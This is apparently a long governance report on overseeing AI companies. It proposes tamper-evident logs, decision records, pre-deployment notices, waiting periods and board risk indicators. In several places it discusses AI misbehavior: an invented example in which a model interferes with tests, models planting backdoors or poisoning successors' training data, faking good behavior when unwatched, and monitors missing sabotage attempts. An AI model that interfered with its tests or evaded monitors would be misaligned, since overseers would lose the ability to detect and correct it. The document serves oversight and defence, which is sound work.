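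The log can store only a hash of each entry's details, while the details themselves stay encrypted outside it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. But each batch of events also has a master key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch.

This encryption also protects the company, since a thief could otherwise learn which machines hold the weights and whose passwords open them. The details need at least one copy in a separate place, because the hashes can't restore lost data. Without that copy, an administrator who can't alter an entry unnoticed might destroy the details and blame a disk failure.

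## Keeping a read-only record of training and deployment decisions

Overseers need a decision record to learn why a company kept training a model, who agreed to continue, and whether anyone objected. An access log can show that an engineer copied a checkpoint of that model at 02:13 on October 14, but it doesn't include those details. The decision record is a running list of the company's training and deployment decisions, with the people who made each one, the evidence they used and any dissent. People often call it a dashboard because overseers see it as a live page on a screen.

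Overseers can read the record but can't edit or download it. If they could download it, one stolen laptop would give a thief the history of every project. Company staff can't edit old entries either. They correct a mistake by adding a new version, and the company puts each entry's hash in the tamper-evident access log. Readers can still remember what they read, so the most sensitive details have to stay out of the entries.

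### Decisions that create an entry

Staff who choose which decisions are important enough to record will tend to leave out the awkward ones. It is safer to tie entries to events that someone can check against other records.

| Decision | When it needs an entry | What the entry must include |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or scaling up a run | The run will use more than a set amount of computing power | Its purpose, and the point at which someone must decide again |
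| Changing a run after a warning | Staff go back to a checkpoint, add data or repair a task because of something the model did | What they saw and what they changed |
| Judging a capability threshold | Staff conclude that a model has or hasn't reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards | Scores, the margin, and any tests nobody ran |
| Waiving a safeguard | Staff skip or weaken a required control | An end date, and who can extend it |
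| Widening internal use | A model gets new users, tasks or permissions | What the model can alter, and who reviews its work |
| Releasing | People outside the company get access | Differences between the tested and released versions |

The entry for changes after a warning comes from a July 2026 proposal by Apollo Research, which calls the practice a "process review". Each time a developer branched a training run or added data partway through, it would record what it had observed and how it responded.

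This trigger matters because people can make such a decision without noticing. In the hypothetical thirty-person project, a colleague repaired the disabled test and training went on, but nobody met to discuss whether to continue. A trigger based only on computing power might not have covered a project this small.

### One complete entry

Suppose the project had kept a decision record and had a safety liaison. This invented entry covers the decision to let the model write training code for its successor.

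| Field | What overseers see | What stays in the project's files |
|---|---|---|
| Number | D-0212, version 1 | – |
| Decided, recorded, took effect | November 18 at 15:10, 15:24 and 16:00 | – |
| Type | Wider internal use | – |
| Decision | The model may write training code for its successor | The successor's design |
| Model | Project K, checkpoint 58, with its fingerprint | Weights and architecture |
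| Decided by | Head of research, on the project lead's advice | – |
| Alternatives | Wait two weeks; let the model review code but not write it | – |
| Training compute | 1 to 10 times the previous model's | The exact figure |
| Training method | New; see the clean team's summary, M-9 | The method |
| Evidence | The model interfered with tests in 22 of 400 trials before the repair and 3 of 400 after it; see report E-77 | Transcripts and test prompts |
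| Known gaps | Safety staff tested checkpoint 55, not 58 | – |
| Earlier fixes to this run | Four, two of them in response to the model's reasoning | The data that staff added |
| Dissent | Safety liaison: "It still interferes, and we tested an older version. Wait two weeks." | – |
| Reply | Head of research: an engineer will check every change, so waiting adds little | – |
| Conditions | An engineer approves each code change; use stops if a monitor flags interference | The monitor's settings |
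| Lapses | December 18, or when a new checkpoint replaces 58 | – |

A director can see from this entry that safety staff tested a different version from the one engineers will use, and can ask for a new test without learning anything about the training method.

The compute figure is a range, and the method and transcripts appear only as references. An overseer who needs report E-77 can ask to read it on site. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organizations that can't share their raw records publish signed references like these, with a few harmless fields. If the reference includes the document's hash, the overseer can also check that the document the company later produces is the same one.

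The last row adapts an idea from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Approvals need to do the same, because an approval for checkpoint 58 is weak evidence about checkpoint 70.

### Choices in running the record

Software should fill in whatever it can measure, such as times, fingerprints and test scores, and people should write the reasons and the dissent. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that supports both. An add-on to the training software records runs and test results, and anyone approving or waiving something enters their name, their reason and the scope of the decision in a separate tool. The library is a proof of concept, but it suggests staff could record a decision without much extra work.

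Most overseers should see each new entry immediately. A delay would make a stolen account less useful, but an overseer on a 30-day delay would not learn of the decision in the example until the day it lapsed.

Not every overseer needs to open every entry. A liaison might read one project's entries, while the board's technical reader reads them all. If the company numbers its entries in a single sequence, someone who can't open entry D-0213 still knows it exists and can ask what kind of decision it was.

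Readers also need a search function and alerts for waivers, dissent and approvals that are about to lapse. Searches reveal what an overseer suspects, so project leads should not be able to see who has been looking at their work. Security staff should watch for any account that pages through hundreds of entries.

The strictest option is to let a decision take effect only once it is in the record. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a recorded approval before any deployment can finish. The software that launches large training runs could similarly require a decision number before starting one. This should apply only to steps that add risk, since nobody should have to fill in a form before stopping a run. The software can confirm that an entry exists, but not whether a manager rushed through the form and approved everything without proper review.

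### The nuclear data link

US nuclear plants have had a live link to their regulator, the NRC, for more than thirty years. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency had to get readings by telephone. This was slow, and mistakes led experts to investigate problems that didn't exist. *Emergency Response Data System*, NRC guidance published in 2022, describes the automatic link that the agency set up in 1991 and 1992.

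Before designing the link, the NRC decided what its role in an emergency would be. Its main job is to make sure that the plant's operator gives sound advice about protecting people nearby. For that it needs to know the condition of the reactor core, its cooling and the containment building, how much radioactivity is escaping, and the weather. A pressurized-water reactor sends 30 types of reading every 15 seconds, from coolant temperature to wind direction, each with a tag that shows whether it is reliable.

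The operator must switch on the data link within an hour of declaring an Alert or a more serious emergency. The NRC can't open the link itself, and the operator doesn't have to send readings from before that moment. The NRC can share the data with nearby states, but each state gets data only from the plants whose emergency zones it falls within. The NRC and the plants test the link every quarter. They also keep a phone line open, because no one can tell from instrument readings what the operator is doing or why.

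The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) reports that in early trials with two power companies, NRC teams made fewer simple requests for data and asked more about the plant's overall condition and the repairs under consideration. This is modest evidence, because the agency gave no figures and was trying to persuade other plants to join. Still, the same change would probably happen in a boardroom, where directors who had already read entry D-0212 could spend the meeting asking why safety staff tested the wrong checkpoint.

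An AI company should adopt some features of the link but not others. Plants must isolate the link from any safety system it connects to. A company could likewise copy the entries in its record to a separate system for overseers, so that someone who steals an overseer's account can't use it to reach the weights. Plants must also report any changes to the readings they send. An AI company should do the same when it changes what a field means, since redefining a score can hide a trend.

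The activation rule would be a poor model, because it would let an AI company decide when its overseers could start watching. The link also isn't designed to reveal slow problems like the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC now encourages plants to transmit all the time, and a decision record should run continuously from the start. Joining was voluntary at first, but the NRC later made the link compulsory at every operating plant.

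The comparison is limited because the link carries instrument readings, while much of a decision record consists of reasons and judgments. The NRC still gets reasons and judgments by phone, and entering them automatically can't make them accurate.

A live view may also tempt overseers to start running things. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky worried that an earlier version of the link would change the agency's role in an emergency, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Nuclear Data Link* (1980). In a second letter that November, the committee recommended further investigation before the NRC committed to a particular system. By 1989, the NRC was telling plants that its role would stay the same and only the speed of its work would change. Directors face a similar temptation. If they begin to approve every run, they will end up checking their own decisions. The company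 should therefore agree with them in advance which entries need their approval and which they only read.

### Proposals for AI companies

Apollo Research's process review comes closest to this design. Apollo Research thinks developers could agree on a common log format and share the resulting log, redacted if necessary, with outside reviewers. Reviewers might eventually be able to compare how heavily different companies intervene in their training runs. Apollo Research says developers already examine their own runs to varying degrees, but it names no company that shares such a log.

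Other proposals cover parts of the design. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to governance records and to information about how a company allocates its computing power. They also want major changes and serious incidents to trigger a review, and an alert from the decision record could start one. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a dedicated team and an oversight board to supervise decisions about internal deployment, and both would be obvious readers of the record.

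These are all recommendations, not descriptions of a system in use. Even embedded evaluators who follow a company's decisions, as Accenture's will at Anthropic, would need a complete list of those decisions to know which ones they had missed.

### How the record can fail

An entry written a week after the decision may describe what staff wish they had considered. An overseer can check for late entries by comparing the record with the access log. If D-0212 dates the decision November 18, but the model's account gained permission to edit training code on November 16, staff wrote the entry after the access change. Other signs of late entries are evidence dated after the decision and a burst of new entries just before each board meeting. Some late entries are unavoidable in an emergency, and staff should mark them as late.

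Decisions made in chat may never reach the record. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot, and note that the relevant facts are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. It would be better to let staff turn a chat thread into an entry with one click than to ban decisions in chat, which probably wouldn't work because people settle things where they are already talking. To test for missing entries, an overseer can sample as with the access log, picking 30 new runs and permissions from the company's computing and access records and looking for the recorded decision behind each. If 10 percent of all new runs and permissions have no entry, the overseer has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one gap.

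Status colors can hide disagreement. If five reviewers are satisfied and two think the model is dangerous, a page that shows green for "most reviewers agree" is accurate but misleading. The NRC similarly prefers separate temperatures for each of a reactor's coolant loops to a single average, because an accident may affect only one loop. A decision record should show the number of objections next to any color, and the people who objected should write their own entries, which the decision-maker can answer but not change. To test whether the record includes all objections, an overseer can choose ten green entries, ask everyone involved in private what they thought at the time, and count the objections that are missing. If the record never contains any objections, staff may be afraid to put them in writing.

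The last failure is a record so long that nobody reads it. If the triggers produce 60 entries a week and each takes ten minutes to read, a reader needs ten hours a week. Part-time directors can't manage that, so they will depend on alerts, summary measures and a technical reader.

A drill can show whether the person reading the record would notice a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system lets plants send simulated data to a separate server, so that it never mixes with real readings. An AI company could likewise put a copy of last month's record on a separate server and add an invented waiver that expired three weeks ago but that staff kept relying on. If the reader takes more than a few days to find it, the company needs better alerts, fewer trivial entries or a second reader.

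## Requiring notice before a model is used internally

A notice requirement makes the company tell overseers days or weeks before staff start using a model or give it a riskier job. In the invented entry D-0212, by contrast, staff recorded at 15:24 that the model could write its successor's training code, and the model started at 16:00. An overseer who opened the entry immediately would have had 36 minutes to notice that safety staff had tested the wrong checkpoint and persuade someone to wait.

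### Why internal use carries its own risks

A company can start using a model internally as soon as a checkpoint is good enough, often well before the model is ready for customers. It has a strong reason to do so, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose models can do some of the researchers' work will pull further ahead of its rivals. They expect companies to use a growing number of models only internally, possibly for as long as the models are in use. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be an early example.

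*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how models used inside a company differ from the ones customers get. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. If a public model misbehaves, users or journalists may notice, but they never see an internal one. The damage can also outlast the model, because a flaw it introduces into its successor's training data could end up in a product years later.

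A company can use a model internally for weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7.

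Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says staff were using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic worried about, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

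According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviors emerged only after the one-day review, during monitored internal use, and nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the final one. Anthropic's own systems were therefore exposed to a worse-behaved model than the one it announced. A longer review might have found more, but probably not everything, because long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in advance.

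### What should trigger a notice

| Trigger | What overseers learn in time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| First staff use | The model exists | It covers every harmless trial |
| Write access to company systems | The model can change code or data | An engineer pastes in the model's code by hand |
| A jump in capability | Earlier tests may no longer apply | Many small gains never count as a jump |
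| Use in AI research | The model may shape its successor | Staff call the work product engineering |

The first trigger would have required the hypothetical thirty-person project to notify overseers about the model before it disabled the test. The last would not have required notice until a month after the repair, when the model was about to start work on its successor's code.

The exact wording matters as much as the choice of trigger. Suppose a company trains a model for ten weeks and saves a checkpoint every four hours, for a total of 420. Automated tests run on every checkpoint, and engineers try some of them in their own work. The model's score on a capability test rises steadily from 20 to 62 out of 100, about 0.1 points per checkpoint.

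| Rule | Notices in ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Any use of a new checkpoint | 420 |
| A gain of 10 points over the previous checkpoint | 0 |
| A gain of 10 points since the last capability notice, starting from 20 | 4 |
| The same, plus first staff use, first write access and first use in AI research | Up to 7 |

Under the first rule, an overseer who spends 20 minutes on each notice needs 14 hours a week. They will soon start skimming and have trouble telling the notice that matters from the other 419. Under the second rule, the score more than triples without triggering a notice. The third rule fixes this by adding up the small gains, and the last rule also requires notice of new uses that leave the score unchanged.

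Even the last rule would not cover a change in behavior that leaves the score and permissions unchanged, such as a model learning to switch off tests. Kwon and Casper suggest that patterns of concerning behavior could also trigger an assessment, and a notice rule should include these patterns. They also discuss a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. This limit is hard to game and would work well as a backstop, though it may not correspond closely to risk.

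Whatever triggers the notice requirement, the deadline should be counted from an event that others can check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had a weaker rule when staff began using Mythos Preview. It required the company to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. But the policy set no deadline for making that determination, as the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* points out.

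Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after internal use began. It complied with the 30-day rule if it made the determination on March 8 or later, or if it never considered the model to be covered. The post doesn't establish whether Anthropic broke the rule, and outsiders could not easily find out. There would be much less room for dispute if the deadline were counted from when the first employee's account gained access to the model.

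### What a notice says and what its readers can do

Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card, a document describing a model's capabilities, tests and safety measures, before internal use. Cleared staff and the relevant government agencies would receive it. A full card takes time to write, so a notice could be a single page that links to the card when it is ready. The page should cover:

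- the version, with its fingerprint
- who will use it, for what, and from which date
- what it can read, change or start
- which of the usual safeguards it lacks
- which tests staff have finished and which they have skipped
- who monitors it and who can switch it off

Safety staff, embedded evaluators and the board's technical reader should all get the notice on the same day. A government agency could get it too, perhaps only for models above a set level of capability.

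The recipients of a notice need different powers. Evaluators only need to read it, since they can still warn the board. The head of safety should be able to delay the use for a fixed period, say ten working days, after which it goes ahead unless the board extends the delay. The board should be able to forbid the use.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for treating silence as consent. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before a trial. The company can normally start after 30 days if the agency hasn't objected. This keeps an overworked reader from holding up harmless projects, but it also means that an unread notice has no effect. The AI company should therefore record who read each notice.

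Amodei also says the government should be able to block internal training or use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids secretive decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees, but he doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

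How early the notice should come depends on what its readers will do with it. Two days is enough to check that staff tested the right version. Repeating the tests could take the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluations.

The experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a company should give notice twice, first before a small group starts using the model under close monitoring and again before everyone at the company gets it. The second notice would include a report on what the small group saw. Anthropic has since done something similar. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

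### What the law requires

Three sets of rules say something about internal use. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of them in January 2026.

| Law | What companies must do about internal use | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Explain how they assess catastrophic risks from it; review the assessment when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside | Confidential summaries every quarter; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
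| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Confidential summaries every quarter; critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, if the Act applies | A general description of the company's procedures; serious incidents |

Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply to large frontier developers and are nearly identical on this point. Section 22757.12 of SB 53 and section 1421 of the RAISE Act both require companies to consider the risk that a model might get around oversight. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in November.

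None of the provisions Kwon and Casper describe requires a company to tell officials before it starts using a model internally. A model put into use the day after a quarterly summary could run for about three months before the next one. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the reports companies must publish when they deploy a model don't cover purely internal use.

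#### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Neither state defines "extensively", so each company decides when trying a model out has turned into relying on it. The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Companies largely decide which changes matter, too. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was big enough to report. The 10-point rule that never produced a notice has the same problem. The EU's Code of Practice does better because it calls for new evaluations when a model gets more computing power or new abilities to act. But the company still judges whether a change has undermined its earlier case that the model is safe.

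Officials also can't ask about a model they have never heard of. New York makes large developers register and renew every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California has no register. Even when officials hear of a model, the quarterly summaries leave out the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides a way to verify the summaries. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. With an automatic notice, officials would learn of the model without having to ask, provided the company sends it.

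#### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use starts with Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the company's own use. On that reading, a company that uses a system inside its EU offices has obligations under the Act.

The rules are less clear for general-purpose models, which Article 2(1)(a) mentions only in the context of companies placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper address this by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, under which a model should count as being on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Most models that do real work inside a company are part of such a system, because staff have connected them to tools and data.

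A company could reply that recitals help interpret a law but can't create duties by themselves. It could also point out that Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarizes meetings would probably be exempt, but one that writes the training code for next year's product arguably wouldn't be, because the product depends on its work.

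Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it fits models built for safety experiments, but not models that speed up commercial development. That seems the better reading, but the exemption's boundaries remain untested. Even if the Act does apply, the Code requires the detailed report only when a company places the model on the market, so European officials could still learn very little about an internal model.

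### Waiting periods

With notice, overseers know what is coming, and a waiting period gives them time to act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic is trying a much shorter version of it.

| | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days after training | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it |
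| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| What must wait | Research to make future models more capable | Using the model to improve future frontier models |
| Who must comply | Anthropic, by choice | All frontier companies |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

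If the wait for Mythos Preview had started on February 24, a 14-day wait would have ended on March 10, four weeks before the public knew about the model. A 60-day wait would have ended on April 25. Neither would have stopped staff from using the model for other work, such as security. The 14-day pledge runs from the end of training, so it is unclear whether researchers may use a late checkpoint while training continues. Anthropic should rule this out, because otherwise researchers could use the most useful checkpoint before the wait begins.

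Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can control, the waits add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

Forecasters have estimated the effect in more detail:

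| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

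The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others are Lifland's medians. Both sets of figures come from AI Futures Project models, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

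Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even the longer wait therefore does little to slow AI down. It is more useful to an overseer, because 60 days is long enough to test a model, question staff and get a decision from the board before the company uses the model to develop its successor. Fourteen days is enough to check the company's own tests but probably too short for much new work. Lifland also sees value in the practice that a waiting period gives.

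### Objections and replies

If the previous model is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock argue, companies should lose little by using it for a few more weeks. They will still complain about the delay, since their engineers want the newest model as soon as it works. They lose more when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when overseers most need the time. Some uses can't wait, such as fixing a security hole that only the new model can find. The rules could let staff start that work at once, provided they send the notice at the same time and use the model only for that task.

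Leaks are a more serious concern. A notice reveals that a new model exists and roughly what it can do, which a rival could use to plan its own releases. Kwon and Casper accept that secrets could escape through a security breach or public-records laws, but they respond that other high-stakes industries already give regulators confidential information. A legislature could exempt notices from those laws, and overseers could read them on the company's system, with test scores given as ranges. The information still at risk is much less valuable than weights or a training method.

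The boundary between research and use will never be perfectly clear, because a model that helps with an experiment is doing useful work while being tested. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, whatever the company calls it, but concede that officials would find this hard to verify. A model's permissions are easier to check, since the company's access controls already record whether it can change code or start a training run. In doubtful cases, staff should send the notice, which need only be a page long.

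A law would make every company in the United States wait, which is why Amodei wants one, but it wouldn't bind rivals in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes and agrees with Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an international agreement as well.

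Their disagreement matters most for long waits. A 90-day wait that a foreign rival ignores could shrink a company's lead with every new generation of models. A notice that overseers can only read doesn't delay the model, so a company can't cite faster rivals as a reason not to send one.

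## Choosing risk reports and indicators for directors

Directors receive notices and decision entries one at a time. To judge whether safeguards are keeping up with the company's models, they also need a regular risk report and a few measures they can track from quarter to quarter.

A board can refuse or delay a use of a model, set a limit, pay for more staff, replace a manager or bring in an outside investigator. The reports it receives should help it choose among these actions. Directors can make a decision if they learn that 1,400 alerts have waited more than a week and that clearing them will require either six more reviewers or half as many agents, but not if they learn only that the model's alignment score was 0.83.

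Current risk reports are too long for directors. Anthropic's latest is 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and would take a director more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. The board needs a two- or three-page summary with references to the full report.

The summary should have the same format every quarter, so that directors notice if a measure disappears just as its results worsen. Definitions need to stay the same too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including an updated threshold for AI that automates research. Other companies should also list such changes, because "low" risk may mean something different under a new threshold. If several companies used one format, directors could also ask why a rival reviews its alerts in hours when their own company takes days.

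### A template for internal-use reports

The most complete template so far is in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They designed the template to suit the California, New York and EU rules on internal use.

The first part of the template covers whether a report is due. A model is in scope if it poses more risk than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes hidden goals harder to rule out. The company then checks whether it has a safety case for the model and whether that case still holds. If the risk has grown or a serious, unforeseen incident has occurred, the company updates the case within 14 days. It also reports every quarter, in case many small changes have added up to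 a large one.

In the hypothetical thirty-person project, a report would have been due about two weeks before the model began writing its successor's code, but only if someone had recognized the disabled test as a serious incident.

The main part of the report argues that using the model internally adds little risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. It deals separately with models that misbehave on their own and with insiders who misuse, steal or alter a model. For each danger, it considers means, motive and opportunity.

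| | Evidence about the model | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and hacking tests; ability to reason without monitors noticing | How much more the model helps with weapons than public models do |
| Motive | Behavior when it seems unwatched; cheating on tasks; odd incidents in daily use | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged |
| Opportunity | Permissions; share of its code that nobody reviews; results of attempts to defeat the controls | Number of people at each access level; logging; limits on copying |

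Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments based on opportunity are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. The researchers think motive will probably matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behavior.

The template also requires a report to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, acknowledge uncertainty, and explain why it leaves out any of the listed evidence. Without that explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Prompts and scoring methods go in a technical annex. The material on insiders goes to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the defenses would help a thief.

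Delaney and colleagues wrote the template for safety teams and regulators, so it has no short version for directors. Its comparison with public systems becomes less demanding as those systems grow more dangerous, so directors should also ask how large the absolute risk is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In May, METR found that the February report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample. The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, so a board that relied on the report would have reached the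 right conclusion without good grounds.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. They judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is an argument from means, so directors should ask how many more generations of models it will cover. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

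A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board that saw only the "low" rating would have missed this. Each rating should therefore come with the distance to the next threshold and the date when staff expect the models to reach it.

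METR's May review also asked Anthropic for evidence that would show AI progress earlier. Oil refinery operators learned the value of early indicators from a disaster.

### Leading and lagging indicators

In March 2005, workers restarting part of BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had relied heavily on its rate of personal injuries, which was low, but a plant can prevent most falls and cuts and still be at high risk of an explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that the injury rate had given a false picture of the danger. It called for better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that groups them into four tiers. The last column below suggests equivalents for an AI company.

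| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large or very harmful release of material | Someone steals weights, or a model damages outside systems |
| 2 | A smaller release | A model enters a system without permission, and staff contain it |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, or equipment leaves its safe range | A monitor blocks an agent, or a model switches off a test |
| 4 | Late inspections, missed training, overdue repairs | Unread alerts, expired waivers, overdue fixes |

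Tier 1 is the most lagging and tier 4 the most leading. A board that sees only tiers 1 and 2 learns about a weakness after it has caused harm. But leading indicators are harder to compare. The refinery standard defines tiers 1 and 2 closely enough for companies to publish comparable figures, while each site chooses many of its own measures for tiers 3 and 4. AI companies would probably face the same problem, because an alert at one company may be a routine message at another.

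Leading indicators can also be ambiguous. If monitors block twice as many actions this quarter, the models may be behaving worse or the monitors may have improved. Directors can't tell which without a second measure, such as how many planted violations the monitors catch.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

An indicator is more useful if the company has already decided what to do when it changes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a risk tolerance, the level of risk a company commits not to exceed. Its example is an annual chance of at most 10 percent that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

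The company then sets thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator measures a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the protection works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or development stops until it does. Setting any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

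A simplified, invented example shows how. Suppose that a company's agents take N actions a year, that a fraction r of those actions are serious sabotage attempts, and that monitors catch a fraction d of the attempts. The expected number of missed attempts is:

N × r × (1 − d)

A model that takes 100 million actions a year and makes one attempt per 5 million actions will make 20 attempts a year. If the board tolerates one missed attempt a year, monitors must catch at least 95 percent. If a new model makes twice as many attempts, they must catch at least 97.5 percent. If they can't, the company has to use the model less or wait until they can.

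Nobody knows r, so the company has to estimate it from tests. Campos and colleagues would ask experts to link test scores to real harm, which leaves a lot to judgment. They also want regulators to set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does this for AI, the board should approve the tolerance, since managers who want to use the model have a reason to set it high.

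Companies' written policies fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Many of the policies say the company "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so a director can't tell what would trigger one.

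A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 percent overall. On governance alone it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent, so boards could ask for many governance measures that at least one company has already promised. However, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and the nonprofit SaferAI produced both the study and the framework behind its criteria.

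### Ten indicators for a board

The proposed indicators below are based partly on the evidence that Delaney and colleagues list. The first eight are leading and the last two are lagging.

| Indicator | Formula | What a bad figure warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored share | Monitored agent actions ÷ all agent actions | Places where nobody would see misbehavior |
| Detection rate | Planted violations that monitors flag ÷ all planted violations | Monitors that run but miss things |
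| Time to review | Time of human decision − time of alert; report the median and the oldest open alert | Too few reviewers, or alerts nobody owns |
| Waivers outstanding | Safeguard waivers in force, and how many are past their end date | Temporary exceptions becoming permanent |
| Days from evaluation to use | Date use began − date staff finished testing that version | Rushed decisions (negative if use came first) |
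| Overdue fixes | Open fixes past their original deadline ÷ all open fixes | Known weaknesses that nobody is repairing |
| Unreviewed code | AI-written changes merged without human review ÷ all AI-written changes merged | Flaws that could reach the next model |
| Reduced-safeguard access | Number of people and agents able to use versions that rarely refuse requests | More ways for an insider to misuse a model |
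| Serious misbehavior | Confirmed cases, with the rate per million monitored actions | A model whose behavior is getting worse |
| Incidents found late | Serious incidents that routine monitoring missed ÷ all serious incidents | Blind spots in the other nine measures |

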